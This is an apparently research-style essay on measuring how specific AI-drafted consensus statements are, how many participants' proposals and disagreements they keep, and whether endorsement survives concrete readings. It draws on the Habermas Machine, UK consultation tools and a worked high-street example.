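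Their measure of common ground is based on vetoes. A coalition of voters can block a statement if its share of the voters, plus the share of alternatives that all its members prefer to the statement, exceeds 1. For instance, 30% of voters can block a statement if they all prefer the same 75% of alternatives to it. The statement's score is the largest amount by which any coalition's total exceeds 1, so 0 is best.

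The version that saw only the topic scored better than the one with the 20 statements on five of the six topics. On policing, for example, the averages were 0.0045 and 0.0128 respectively. Versions that also received the voters' rankings, or received descriptions of the voters instead of the statements, did better than the topic-only version on all six topics. The differences were small, since all these averages were below 0.025. In a mixed population, a statement written from the topic alone can therefore look almost as good as one written for the group, and endorsement alone would hardly distinguish them.

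When all the voters were conservatives, however, the topic-only version did worse than picking one of the existing statements at random, both on abortion (an average of 0.28, against 0.18 for random choice) and on the environment. Chooi and colleagues had expected it to do poorly with this group because companies train these models to suit the general public. The voters were simulated, so real people might react differently, but a group swap should include some groups with unusual views.

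### A swap test on the Habermas Machine's statements

No published study appears to have run either swap test on consensus statements, but the public data from the Habermas Machine would be enough for both. For their reanalysis, Dong and colleagues prepared winning statements on eight questions about UK policy, with 72 to 82 statements per question from 36 to 41 groups. Most groups supplied two statements, a draft and a revision. The drafts suit a swap test better because the model wrote them from the members' opinions alone, while the revisions also reflect criticism that a reader wouldn't see.

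For the topic swap, a researcher could take 36 drafts on each question, 288 in all. If readers matched 50% of them to the right question, the 95% interval would be roughly 44% to 56%, which corresponds to a minimum of 0.44 to 0.78 bits of information. Masking text that repeats the question could also hide the group's answer. One winning statement begins "Yes, we should be trying to reduce the number of people in prison", which gives the answer while repeating nearly the whole question. Even with that sentence masked, the word "rehabilitation" later in the statement would still reveal the topic.

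The group swap would take more reading. Each member wrote up to 200 words, so four groups of five could produce 4,000 words for a single judgment. A language model can handle that, but human readers would do better with two groups at a time. Since the data are public, the researcher should first check whether the model can complete the statements from memory. It would also be useful to include statements that a model wrote from the question alone, each assigned to a group at random. With four groups, readers should match these correctly only 25% of the time, and a higher figure would suggest a flaw in the test.

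Chooi and colleagues describe an earlier analysis of the Habermas Machine that treated each winning statement as a mixture of the group members' opinions and found that minority opinions had some weight. Repeating that analysis with opinions from other groups on the same topic would show how much of the match between a statement and its group's opinions comes from the topic alone.

The data also include each participant's position on the question before the discussion, on a scale from 1 to 7. Researchers can therefore run the group swap twice, once with groups picked at random and once with groups whose average positions are close. If accuracy were well above 25% with random groups but fell to 25% with similar ones, readers would probably be learning little from the statements beyond which side each group was on.

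## Do participants' concrete proposals and remaining disagreements survive into the text?

Readers may be able to match a statement to the right group even if it leaves out most of what the members asked for. Eli wants the high street closed in the daytime on weekdays, with deliveries exempt. Statement C ("closed to cars at weekends only") includes neither request, and readers cannot tell from it that anyone made them. To find such omissions, a researcher has to start from the participants' opinions and look for each proposal in the statement.

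### From opinions to a list of proposals

A concrete proposal names an actor, an action and any condition or quantity the participant gives, as in "The council should close the high street to cars at weekends". A theme is only a subject people discussed, such as "exemptions". Chloe wants no exemptions and Eli wants one for deliveries, so a summary that lists "exemptions" as a theme covers both of them without including either proposal.

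The researcher extracts every proposal, merges duplicates and records who supports each one. Merging can hide the loss of a proposal. Ben would accept an exemption either for residents and disabled drivers or for deliveries, while Eli insists on one for deliveries. If the researcher merged their proposals into "exempt some drivers", statement D ("closed to cars at weekends only, except to residents and disabled drivers") would seem to include what Eli asked for, although it does not exempt delivery vans. Eli's proposal therefore needs its own entry.

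Each proposal then gets one of four grades:

- Kept: the statement requires what the participant proposed, including any condition.
- Generalised: the statement requires only a weaker version, as when "close it at weekends" becomes "close it at some times".
- Theme only: the statement mentions the subject but requires nothing definite, as with "Any closure should take account of deliveries".
- Lost: the statement contradicts the proposal or contains nothing about it.

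The table counts a resident as supporting a proposal if their position entails it. The table omits Statement A ("safe and pleasant for everyone") because that statement contains none of the seven proposals.

| Proposal | Supporters | B, "closed at some times" | C, "weekends only" | D, "weekends only, except …" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the street to cars at some times | Ana, Ben, Chloe, Eli | kept | kept | kept |
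| Include weekends in the closure | Ben, Chloe | generalised | kept | kept |
| Close it in the daytime on weekdays only | Eli | generalised | lost | lost |
| Exempt either residents and disabled drivers, or deliveries | Ben, Eli | lost | lost | kept |
| Exempt deliveries | Eli | lost | lost | lost |
| Exempt nobody | Chloe | lost | lost | lost |
| Leave the street open | Dev | lost | lost | lost |

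If each proposal counts once per supporter, the total is 12. B keeps 4 of the 12 (0.33), C keeps 6 (0.50) and D keeps 8 (0.67). Giving half credit for generalised proposals would raise B to 0.46, nearly level with C, although C excludes six more of the town's ten policies. A single score hides this choice, so it is better to publish the number of proposals with each grade.

Weighting by supporters also favours people with detailed opinions. Eli appears in four rows of the table, while Ana and Dev appear in one each. A researcher can correct for this by calculating the share of each person's proposals that a statement keeps, then averaging across the five people, which gives 0.38 for B, 0.52 for C and 0.63 for D. Even then, people may still reject a statement with a high score. For example, D keeps two of Eli's four proposals but excludes the only policy he accepts.

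### Deciding which losses count

No statement could keep all seven proposals, because some of them contradict each other. No single policy on the town's list can keep more than 9 out of 12. One policy that reaches this maximum is a weekend closure with deliveries exempt. Only Ana and Ben accept it, and only they accept D, so the two policies are equally popular and equally specific. However, Eli asked for the delivery exemption, while nobody specifically asked for the exemption in D. Neither endorsement nor the exclusion rate would show this difference.

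A good consensus statement has to drop some proposals, so the researcher needs a rule for which losses count against it. One reasonable rule excuses a loss in three situations:

- The proposal conflicts with something in the statement that has at least as much support.
- It has fewer supporters than a minimum set in advance.
- It has nothing to do with the question, like the colour of the benches.

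D replaces the weekday closure, the open street and the demand for no exemptions with more popular alternatives, so the rule excuses their omission if the minimum is one supporter. It doesn't excuse the omission of the deliveries exemption. C contains nothing about exemptions, so all three exemption proposals count as losses.

The minimum number of supporters matters most in large consultations, where one disabled driver may raise a problem that a thousand other people haven't noticed. Accuracy figures can't settle what that minimum should be. *When Models Disagree* (2026), a study of AI analysis of public comments, cites earlier research on how automated sorting in public services builds in contested value choices that accuracy metrics don't reveal. The town should agree on the minimum before anyone sees a draft, for the same reason it should choose its list of policies in advance.

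### What evaluations of consultation tools measure

Many tools that summarise public input work with themes. On Pol.is, participants write short statements and vote on each other's, so a proposal keeps its original wording until somebody summarises the results. Talk to the City uses a language model to extract claims from comments and group them by topic. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, describes the output of its Sensemaker tool as topics, themes and areas of alignment. It has applied the tool to a large public conversation in Bowling Green, Kentucky. The UK government uses two similar tools to analyse consultations and has published detailed comparisons of their output with human coding.

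The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) tests the tool on 11 questions with about 9,100 responses. The tool found 75% of the 165 themes that human researchers had identified without seeing its results, ranging from 57% to 85% for individual questions. Only half of the tool's themes matched one on the human list, but some of the others may have been real themes that the researchers had missed or considered minor. A language model decided which themes matched, and its errors affect these figures.

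In live use, on 32 questions with 198,000 responses, the tool found 90% of the main themes on the final list. It did equally well on rare ideas that matter for policy, which the department calls "golden insights". But the reviewers made the final list by correcting the tool's own list after reading a sample of responses. They could easily have overlooked a rare proposal missing from both the tool's list and their sample.

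Neither figure measures how many concrete proposals survive. The reviewers removed some themes because they were "too specific". That may be sensible in a list of themes, but it could remove what a council needs. Some reviewers also struggled to choose between a general theme on accessible travel and separate themes for each mode of transport. The tool has an optional setting that flags responses containing concrete proposals, and a town could use it to collect the proposals before anyone groups them.

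The other tool, Consult, sorts responses into themes that officials have approved. In the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses to a consultation on UK disability benefits. The evaluation measures agreement with the F1 score, which combines the share of correct themes found with the share of assigned themes that are correct. A perfect match scores 1. Consult scored 0.816 against a single reviewer, while two reviewers scored 0.710 against each other. The Incubator for AI concludes that the tool's results are at least as good as those of a human process.

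This comparison favours the tool, because every reviewer began with Consult's answers and corrected them. Two people who independently correct the same draft will often both end up closer to the draft than to each other, and they may both leave in the same mistake. A UK government press release, *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency*, makes a comparison that is uneven for a different reason, because Consult could match either of two expert groups while each group could match only the other. Consult's results matched those of at least one group almost 83% of the time, and the two groups matched each other 55% of the time.

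The disability benefits evaluation also tested whether the reviewers' corrections changed the ranking of themes, and found that the average theme moved by half a place. This test left out themes that appeared in fewer than 5% of the responses to a question, so a proposal from 200 people in a consultation with 5,000 responses could disappear without affecting the result. Reviewers also marked 4.5% of responses as raising a topic that no theme covered. The themes therefore seem to have missed few topics, but they could still lose details, because a proposal to "exempt deliveries" would count as covered by a theme called "exemptions".

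There is some evidence that language models group ideas more broadly than people do. In *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis* (2026), a model produced fewer and larger themes than a human analyst working on the same interviews. One of the human coders in *LLMs for Survey Text Analysis* (2026) complained that GPT-5 combined several of the coder's themes into one that didn't fully capture the response, but was still comfortable using the model for the rest of the analysis. These are small comparisons, and broad themes are often useful in a summary. But a drafting model that is given only the themes can't restore the conditions that the grouping removed.

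### Flaws in the list of key points

Key point analysis is the research closest to counting proposals. It turns a collection of arguments into a short list of points and records how many arguments support each one. Researchers usually score a system by comparing its list with a reference list, much as the town would compare a draft with its list of proposals. In *Key Point Analysis Needs Structure Recovery*, Shi and Cocarascu (2026) checked whether the reference list is good enough for this purpose by having people examine the test data of ArgKP21, a widely used dataset, and lists written by a language model with no special training for the task.

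| What the annotators judged | Reference data | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments under a key point that express its reasoning | 68% | 86% |
| Key points that add a distinct idea | 53% | 95% |

Some arguments in the reference data were also labelled as matching no key point. When annotators rechecked these labels for one topic, they agreed with only about a third. A system with a better list than the reference could therefore get a lower score just for differing from it. Shi and Cocarascu's check was small, with three topics and one annotator per topic for the 68% figure, but the gaps are large.

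The 53% figure should be read with care because what counts as a duplicate depends on the purpose. In one example, an annotator reduced five key points in favour of compulsory child vaccination to two, "Child vaccination saves lives" and "Children should not suffer from preventable diseases". The annotator treated the points about protecting others and stopping the spread of disease as part of the first. This is reasonable when summarising reasons, but doing the same with proposals would merge "exempt deliveries" with "exempt disabled drivers". Two people should extract the town's proposals independently, and merge two proposals only if any policy that satisfied one would also satisfy the other.

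Once the list is reliable, a language model can do some of the grading. Altemeyer, Eger and colleagues (2025), in *Argument Summarization and its Evaluation in the Era of Large Language Models*, had a model count how many reference points a set of summaries covered, and averaged ten runs. Its coverage scores correlated with human scores at 0.73 to 0.77, depending on the randomness setting. The four human annotators' scores correlated with each other at 0.70 on average, so the model agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed among themselves.

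However, those raters only decided whether a point was covered, not whether a proposal was kept or generalised. A model is most likely to be too generous when making that second distinction. *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges* (2025) reports that an LLM judge sometimes overestimated how well summaries matched the themes in people's answers. Researchers can test for this by deleting a condition from a statement, such as by changing "closed at weekends" to "closed", and checking that the judge lowers the grade from kept to generalised.

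### What a statement can reveal about disagreement

A group can drop a proposal from its recommendation and still record that somebody made it. For example, it could adopt C and add a sentence about Eli's preference for weekdays. Such a sentence can give readers up to four pieces of information:

- that someone disagrees ("Not everyone supports this")
- what they disagree about ("We disagree about exemptions")
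- how many people hold each view ("Two of us want an exemption and one wants none")
- why they hold it ("One of us thinks that the shops could not manage without deliveries")

A consensus statement can mention a disagreement but omit what participants proposed. For example, "Some members raised concerns about deliveries" identifies the subject but not how many members were concerned or whether they wanted more vans or fewer.

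### Finding the disputes

The simplest measure is the share of actual disputes that a reader could identify from the text. A dispute is a question on which one member rejects an answer that another member insists on. The five residents have three disputes: whether to close the street at all, when to close it, and whether to exempt anyone. A reader could identify one of these from "We disagree about when to close the street", which scores 0.33, and none from "Not everyone agreed", which scores 0.

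A drafter could get full marks by listing every imaginable disagreement, so the researcher should also count any disputes the drafter invented. For example, the drafter might write, plausibly but wrongly, that the group is split between exempting deliveries and exempting disabled drivers. Ben accepts either exemption, Chloe accepts neither, and nobody insists on disabled drivers in particular.

Comparing a statement's overall wording with the members' opinions cannot replace this count. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) describes earlier research in which summaries could suppress minority views and still be similar in meaning to the source texts. DeliberationBank's lower scores for people with minority views are another reason to check each dispute separately.

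Cunningham, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*, connect the arguments in a debate to the specific policy provisions that politicians are discussing. They do the same for a summary of the debate and compare the two. One of their measures is the number of arguments for a provision divided by the number for and against it. They also calculate a strength between 0 and 1, where anything above 0.5 means that the provision received net support. If nobody replies to anyone else's argument, the values they use in their examples give:

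strength = 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8^against − 0.8^for)

where "for" and "against" are the numbers of arguments on each side.

Suppose each of the five residents makes one argument about closing the street at weekends only. Ana, Ben and Chloe argue for it, and Dev and Eli argue against it. The table compares this debate with two possible summaries:

| Text | Arguments for | Arguments against | Share in favour | Strength |
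|---|---|---|---|---|
| The debate | 3 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Summary with one argument per side | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Summary without the opponents | 3 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.74 |

Cunningham and colleagues check whether a summary preserves net support or net opposition. The summary that leaves out both opponents passes because the provision still has net support, while the one with an argument from each side fails. Under a stricter check, which requires the strength to stay within a chosen margin (0.1 in their example), the first summary fails and the second passes. The stricter check is clearly better for consensus statements, because readers of a statement that preserves only the winning side can't tell that a minority disagreed.

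Automating the comparison introduces errors. Cunningham and colleagues had experts label pairs of arguments as supporting, attacking or neither, and two experts chose the same label 76.6% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5, which the researchers used to map the debates, matched the experts' final label for 68% of the pairs. A difference between a debate and its summary could therefore come partly from the model's labelling errors. The method also counts arguments rather than people, so four points from one resident would look the same as one point from each of four residents.

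### Getting the proportions right

When a statement contains numbers, a researcher can compare them with the members' own answers to the same question. If r is the share that the statement gives for each view and p is the true share, the error is:

error = ½ × the sum of |r − p| over all the views

The error in a reported split is the smallest share of the group that would have to change their view to make the statement correct. Ben and Eli want an exemption, Chloe wants none, and Ana and Dev either have no preference or reject the closure itself. A draft that gives the split as "four for an exemption and one against" has an error of 0.4, because it counts Ana and Dev, two of the five residents, as supporters.

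Open-ended consultations make it easy to underestimate how many people care about an issue. If 30% of responses mention deliveries, more than 30% of people may care about them, because some may not have thought to mention them. To find the true share, the group has to ask every member the same question.

Many statements contain no numbers, so readers may judge how common a view is by how much space it gets. Researchers disagree about how to divide that space fairly. *WARP* (2026) uses a prompt that tells an LLM judge to prefer answers in which a dominant opinion dominates, and that describes giving equal weight to a 10% minority and a 70% majority as misleading. *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* (2024) argues against simple proportional representation, because many of the source texts repeat the same information. It tested 13 language models with its own measures and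 found that most over-represented some groups.

A statement can avoid much of this conflict by giving explicit numbers. If readers learn both percentages, a simple view shared by 70% of a group can take one sentence, even if a complicated objection from 10% may need three. Prompting may also help. Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025) found in *REFER* that prompts that frame opinions in terms of frequencies made language models' summaries fairer, especially with larger models.

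Even when the drafting process is fair, readers need numbers to know how many participants hold a minority view. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, report that the Habermas Machine weighted minority views in proportion to their size in its first drafts, and more heavily after members had criticised the drafts. But even if Dev's opinion influenced every sentence, readers couldn't tell that one resident in five opposes any closure unless the statement included that figure.

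### Asking outsiders to estimate the split

The most direct test is to give the statement to people who know nothing about the group and ask them how its members' views are divided. For the high street, the question could be "How many of the five would accept a closure at weekends only?" The correct answer is three. A control group should answer after seeing only the topic, because people can sometimes guess the answer without the statement.

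Suppose the control group's average guess is 2.5, while people who read C assume the whole group agreed with it and guess 5. The statement would have increased their error from 0.5 to 2. Consensus statements risk this because words such as "we" and "our group" suggest unanimity. If a revised statement began with "Three of us could accept …", nearly everyone should answer correctly, and the test would mostly show whether they were paying attention. The test is more useful for words such as "most" and "some", which readers may understand differently, and for views that the statement mentions without a number.

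No published study appears to have run this test on consensus statements. The judge prompt in *WARP* sets the right aim, an answer that would give readers "a correct sense of how common each view is". But the judge is a language model that already has the true percentages, so it can only assess whether the emphasis seems appropriate, not what an uninformed reader would learn.

### How human groups record dissent

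Panels that write medical guidelines often use the Delphi method. Experts rate each proposed recommendation anonymously, see a summary of the group's ratings and then rate it again. The final guideline can show the level of agreement, such as 92%, beside each recommendation. Doctors can then see how many experts disagreed, but not what they wanted instead. Organisers may also revise a recommendation between rounds, so agreement could rise from 60% to 92% because the experts changed their minds or because the revision removed the part they disliked. Publishing the earlier wording and its rating would help readers tell which happened.

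*From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) notes that many citizens' assemblies pass on to policymakers only the recommendations that more than 75% of members support. If an assembly doesn't publish the votes, a reader who knows the threshold can tell that fewer than a quarter of members opposed a recommendation, but not whether 76% or 100% supported it. The reader also learns nothing about proposals that 70% supported.

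Some assemblies let dissenting members write a minority report. This preserves their reasons and any alternative they prefer, which a percentage of support can't do. But if the report omits the number of people who signed it, readers may mistake one person's objection for that of a large faction, or the reverse. An AI-written statement could give the number of supporters for each recommendation, followed by a sentence of dissent that the dissenters have approved. A slate of several statements can also make room for their views.

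### The policy and the group need separate scores

A text can be very informative about a group's opinions and still contain no recommendation at all:

| Text | Policies excluded, out of 10 | Disputes identified, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A, "safe and pleasant for everyone" | 0 | 0 |
| D, "closed at weekends only, except to residents and disabled drivers" | 9 | 0 |
| "Four of us want some closure and one wants none. We disagree about when to close the street and whether to exempt anyone." | 0 | 3 |
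| C, followed by the same two sentences | 7 | 3 |

The two sentences about the group's views don't rule out any policy, but a council would learn from them that a closure has broad support, that the times and exemptions still need to be settled, and that at least one resident will object to any decision.

Carnap and Bar-Hillel's formula for information applies to claims about the group as well as claims about the policy. The number of residents who want a closure can be anything from zero to five, which gives six possibilities. If these are weighted equally, "four of us" leaves one possibility and carries 2.58 bits, "most of us" leaves three and carries 1 bit, and "not everyone" leaves five and carries 0.26 bits.

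These bits should not be added to the 3.32 bits that D provides about the policy. If they were, a statement that settles the exemptions could score the same as one that reports how many people want them. Agora's combined quality score has the same problem, because it adds points for acknowledging other perspectives to points for specificity.

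## Does endorsement survive when the wording is made concrete?

All five residents can endorse statement A ("safe and pleasant for everyone") while each has a different high street in mind. The most direct way to find out is a disambiguation probe, in which a researcher writes concrete readings that an endorsed statement permits and asks the endorsers whether they accept each one. Dong and colleagues hypothesised that ambiguity helps people agree by postponing their argument until somebody has to apply the text. With a probe, the group has that argument while it can still change the wording.

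### Two rates

For the high street, the readings of a draft are the policies it permits. Let a(i, r) be 1 if endorser i accepts reading r and 0 otherwise. With E endorsers and R readings:

survival rate = [sum of a(i, r) over all endorsers and readings] / (E × R)

best-reading rate = max over r of [sum of a(i, r) over all endorsers] / E

The survival rate is the average share of endorsers who accept a reading, and the best-reading rate is the share who accept the most popular one.

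This grid lists who accepts each of the nine closures:

| | Nobody exempt | Residents and disabled drivers exempt | Deliveries exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekends only | Ana, Chloe | Ana, Ben | Ana, Ben |
| Weekday daytime only | Ana | Ana | Ana, Eli |
| All week | Ana, Chloe | Ana | Ana |

The grid contains 14 acceptances, and Dev's acceptance of the open street makes 15. If the residents follow the lenient rule and endorse any draft that permits at least one policy they accept, all five endorse A, which permits all ten policies. A researcher who then asked each resident about each policy would ask 50 questions and get 15 yeses. B does not permit the open street, and Dev does not endorse it. C permits only the top row, and D permits only one cell.

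| Statement | Endorsers | Readings | Yes answers | Survival rate | Best-reading rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, "safe and pleasant for everyone" | 5 | 10 | 15 of 50 | 30% | 40% |
| B, "closed to cars at some times" | 4 | 9 | 14 of 36 | 39% | 50% |
| C, "closed at weekends only" | 3 | 3 | 6 of 9 | 67% | 67% |
| D, "closed at weekends only, except to residents and disabled drivers" | 2 | 1 | 2 of 2 | 100% | 100% |

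The best-reading rate rises from 40% to 100% down the table only because fewer people endorse the more specific drafts. The most popular reading of each draft has two supporters. Researchers should therefore also report that reading's support as a share of the whole group, which is 40% for all four drafts.

If the residents followed the suspicious rule instead, they would accept every reading of any draft they endorsed, so the draft's survival rate would be 100%. A probe can therefore give evidence about which rule real people follow more closely.

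A statement can have a high survival rate and still commit its endorsers to very little. If all five residents were happy with all ten policies, A would have a survival rate of 100% but exclude nothing. The survival rate depends on how much the endorsers agree on what the statement leaves open, so it complements the exclusion rate but can't replace it. The best-reading rate is of more practical use, because drafters can use it to check whether a more specific statement would keep most of its support. If 90% of A's endorsers accepted a weekend closure with deliveries exempt, the drafter could have proposed that policy and lost few supporters.

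However, the most popular reading may lead partly by luck. If 20 endorsers each tossed a coin to decide whether to endorse each of ten readings, the most popular reading would get about 67% support on average. A large consultation can avoid this problem by using half of the endorsers to identify the most popular reading and the other half to measure its support.

### Asking people what they meant

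The people who endorsed the statement may never have thought of the researcher's readings. In a variant of the probe, each endorser first writes a sentence or two about what they took the statement to require. The others then say whether they accept each interpretation, without knowing who wrote it.

Suppose the endorsers of A give these answers:

- Ana: a weekend closure with nobody exempt
- Ben: a weekend closure with deliveries exempt
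- Chloe: an all-week closure with nobody exempt
- Dev: an open street
- Eli: a weekday daytime closure with deliveries exempt

The survival rate is 20%, or 4 acceptances out of 20 answers. This excludes the five answers people gave about their own interpretations, which they naturally accept. Including those would raise the rate to 36%, or 9 out of 25.

Some endorsers might just write "The street should be nicer", which would suggest they had no particular policy in mind. If they later rejected a weekend closure, that would not mean they had changed their minds.

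People may also describe the policy they want, regardless of the statement's wording. Researchers can check for this by asking people who rejected the statement what they think it requires. If Dev and Chloe disagree about B but both write that it requires some kind of closure, the wording probably conveys that much. If everyone's interpretation matches their own preference, the wording probably conveys very little.

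### Democratic principles and their applications

Political scientists have long compared support for principles with support for their applications. In *Fundamental Principles of Democracy*, Prothro and Grigg (1960) tested the common claim that democracy needs near-universal agreement on its basic principles. They drew random samples of 1% of the registered voters in two university cities, Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Tallahassee, Florida.

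Interviewers read out five abstract statements, such as "Democracy is the best form of government" and "The minority should be free to criticize majority decisions". Between 94.7% and 98.0% of the voters agreed with each one. The interviewers also asked about ten specific applications of these principles, including whether only taxpayers should vote in a city referendum on a tax-funded project, whether the people should stop a communist who legally won the election for mayor from taking office, and whether someone should be allowed to give a speech in the city against churches and religion.

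None of the ten applications reached 90% agreement. On six, agreement fell between 25% and 75% in both cities, which Prothro and Grigg describe as closer to complete discord than to complete consensus. Most voters gave the answer that conflicted with the abstract principles on four applications in Ann Arbor and six in Tallahassee. More educated voters were more likely to answer consistently with the principles on every question, but 75.8% of highly educated voters in Ann Arbor and 81.5% in Tallahassee would still have let only taxpayers vote on tax-funded projects.

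Prothro and Grigg asked all respondents about the concrete applications, whereas a disambiguation probe goes only to people who endorsed the statement. The difference is small when nearly everyone endorses it. In Tallahassee, 42.0% of respondents would have barred a Black candidate from running for mayor. If at least 94.7% of all respondents there agreed that people in the minority should be free to seek majority support, then more than a third of the sample must have held both views.

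Prothro and Grigg meant their applications to follow logically from the principles, so a voter who accepted a principle and rejected its application was inconsistent. In a probe, however, a reading only has to be compatible with the statement. Ben can endorse B and reject an all-week closure without contradicting himself, because B doesn't require one. Whether such a loss of support indicates evasion is a separate question.

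### Problems with the original study

Prothro and Grigg considered the objection that an application might not follow from its principle, and answered it for the taxpayer question. If every citizen should have an equal chance to influence government policy, and people who pay no tax are citizens, then those people should be allowed to vote. The link to the principle is weaker for the item on whether the American Medical Association has a right to increase doctors' influence by getting them to vote as a bloc. Prothro and Grigg counted "yes" as the democratic answer, but someone could reasonably believe that organised voting gives doctors more than an equal chance.

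They also accepted that voters understood the questions differently. People who would stop a communist from speaking were probably thinking more about communism than about free speech. Similarly, a resident of the town could reject an exemption for deliveries because of a quarrel with one delivery company.

The wording of the questions may have widened the gap. The democratic answer was to agree with all five abstract statements but to disagree with six of the ten applications. People who tend to say yes to interviewers would have raised support for the principles and lowered it for those six applications. This can't be the whole explanation, because voters were also divided over speeches against religion and in favour of communism, where "yes" was the democratic answer.

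Answers to such questions may also predict behaviour poorly. A few months before the survey, a Black candidate had campaigned for mayor of Tallahassee, and Prothro and Grigg report that white residents did not try to obstruct him. A resident who rejects a reading in a survey might likewise do nothing if the council adopted it.

### Later evidence and the choice of applications

*Consensus and Ideology in American Politics* (McClosky, 1964) compared politically active Americans with the general public. According to the lecture slides *The original democracy scale and its re-application*, the surveys covered several thousand people in the 1950s, and both groups overwhelmingly supported abstract principles but gave much less support to specific applications. The politically active were more consistent. Only they widely accepted the rules of the political game, while agreement among the general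 public stayed below 75%. How much endorsement survives concrete wording may therefore depend on who takes part, so it is safest to compare drafts within the same group.

McClosky also cites research on people who fail to see that democratic principles are relevant to a concrete situation. This is another possible reason why support falls when the wording is made concrete. Someone may accept a principle and its consequences but not recognise a particular case as one of those consequences.

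The pattern still appeared in US surveys from 2024, described in Geer and Mchangama's *Americans Love Free Speech, Survey Finds*. Large majorities supported free speech in general, but fewer people supported it for particular controversial speakers.

The main criticism of this research concerned which groups researchers asked about. Sullivan, Piereson and Marcus (1979), in *An Alternative Conceptualization of Political Tolerance*, argued that people can only show tolerance towards a group or idea they object to. A question about communists doesn't test the tolerance of someone who has nothing against communists. If communists become less unpopular, a survey that asks about them will record growing tolerance even if people would treat the groups they now dislike just as badly.

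A probe has the same weakness. Every closure suits Ana, so her answers about closures can't show whether she would accept anything unwelcome for the sake of agreement. One remedy is to ask each endorser to pick the permitted reading they like least and say whether they could accept it. None of A's five endorsers could, compared with one of B's four, one of C's three and both of D's. Those who could are the same people who would endorse each draft under the suspicious rule.

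Sniderman, Brody and Tetlock valued the analysis by Sullivan and his colleagues as a supplement, because it emphasises that even broadly tolerant people can find a particular group unacceptable. But they objected to the claim that it should replace other approaches to tolerance. The least-liked test also works better as a supplement, reported next to the average. Ben accepts two of C's three readings, but a test based only on his least favourite would treat him like someone who accepts none.

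### How much loss is normal?

A concrete reading adds details to the original statement, and people may object to any of them. Suppose a group sincerely agrees on a principle, and a reading adds three details. If 90% of endorsers accept each detail, independently of the others, only 73% will accept all three (0.9³ ≈ 0.73). With five details, the figure falls to 59%. A survival rate of 60% or 70% could therefore occur even when the group sincerely agrees on the principle.

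A researcher can use a specific statement as a baseline by adding as many details to it as to the vague one, then comparing how much endorsement each loses. D has only one reading on the town's list, so its survival rate is automatically 100% unless it is given more detailed readings. For example, "residents" could mean people who live on the high street or everyone in the town. If Ana accepted both meanings and Ben only the first, D's survival rate would be 75%. The details added to each statement should also be about equally controversial. Otherwise a researcher could make A look worse by adding controversial details to A and trivial ones to D.

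The choice of readings can change the result. B's survival rate would be 25% if a researcher tested only the four closures that Ana alone accepts, and 50% with only the other five. Participants who disagree should therefore write the readings. Chloe and Eli could each write one version of B they would welcome and one they fear another resident might propose. As in the variant where people explain what they meant, people's answers to their own readings should not count.

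Endorsers should see the readings in a random order, because an alarming first reading could make them suspicious of the rest. They should also rate the readings on the same scale they used for the statement. If they rated the statement from 1 to 7 but could only accept or reject the readings, some of the apparent loss of endorsement could come from the change of scale. Half of the participants could rate the readings before the statement, which would show whether endorsing the statement first makes people reluctant to reject what it permits.

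Finally, someone has to check that each reading falls under the statement. "The high street should be closed to bicycles at weekends" is concrete, but it isn't a reading of C, which is about cars. Outside readers can do this check by judging whether the text permits the policy, the same question used earlier to measure disagreement over cases. They should answer before seeing how the endorsers responded. Endorsers who reject a reading should also say whether they think the statement rules it out or permits something they don't want. Chloe might insist that A doesn't permit an open street, because one could never be safe and pleasant for everyone. She and Dev would then disagree about what the text means as well as about the policy.

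### Using the probe on AI-written texts

Two recent studies collected much of the data needed to test whether people still endorse a statement once its wording is made concrete. In one of them, Dong and colleagues recorded what people thought each university speech policy permitted, but not whether they would accept it. Adding the question "Would you support this outcome?" could provide that information.

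In the Agora study, the people interviewed about the minimum wage never saw the students' drafts. Researchers could show them a statement such as "Minimum wage should be raised", then ask those who endorse it about increases to $12, $15 and $20. The researchers would have to specify whether each increase is to at least that much or exactly that much. Otherwise someone who wants $20 might accept $15 as a first step, while someone else rejects it as too low.

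The same method would work for public principles on how AI systems should behave. Many people would presumably agree that a chatbot should respect privacy, one of the rules that He and colleagues tested with language models as interpreters. Researchers could ask people who endorse that rule whether the chatbot should refuse to help someone find a former classmate's address, and whether it should refuse to summarise a published memoir that describes the writer's relatives. For comparison, the same people could rate a narrower rule, such as "A chatbot should never reveal a private person's home address", along with readings that specify who counts as a private person.

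## How specific were the statements written by DeepMind's Habermas Machine?

The Habermas Machine is a good system to test with these measures because thousands of people have judged its statements and the data are public. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it with 5,734 participants in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (*Science*, 2024). The paper gives good evidence that people liked the statements, but only indirect evidence of how much the statements committed anyone to. We have to infer that from how the system works, what people rated and what the statements contain.

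### From opinions to a winning statement

Groups of up to five people spent about 15 minutes on each question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. They never talked to each other directly. Each round went as follows:

1. Each member wrote a short opinion.
2. A language model drafted candidate statements from the opinions.
3. A second language model, the reward model, predicted how each member would rank the candidates, given that member's opinion.
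4. A voting rule combined the predicted rankings in a simulated election.
5. The members ranked the statements that the system returned, and the winner became the group's first statement.
6. Each member wrote a critique of it.
7. The system drafted revised statements in response to the critiques, and the members ranked those too.
8. The members chose between the first statement and the winning revision.

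In a later essay, Tessler and colleagues report that they removed parts of the system and found that the simulated election contributed most to the high endorsement. The system can draft 32 or more candidates, so the choice among them matters a great deal, and voting rules differ greatly in how they treat an empty statement.

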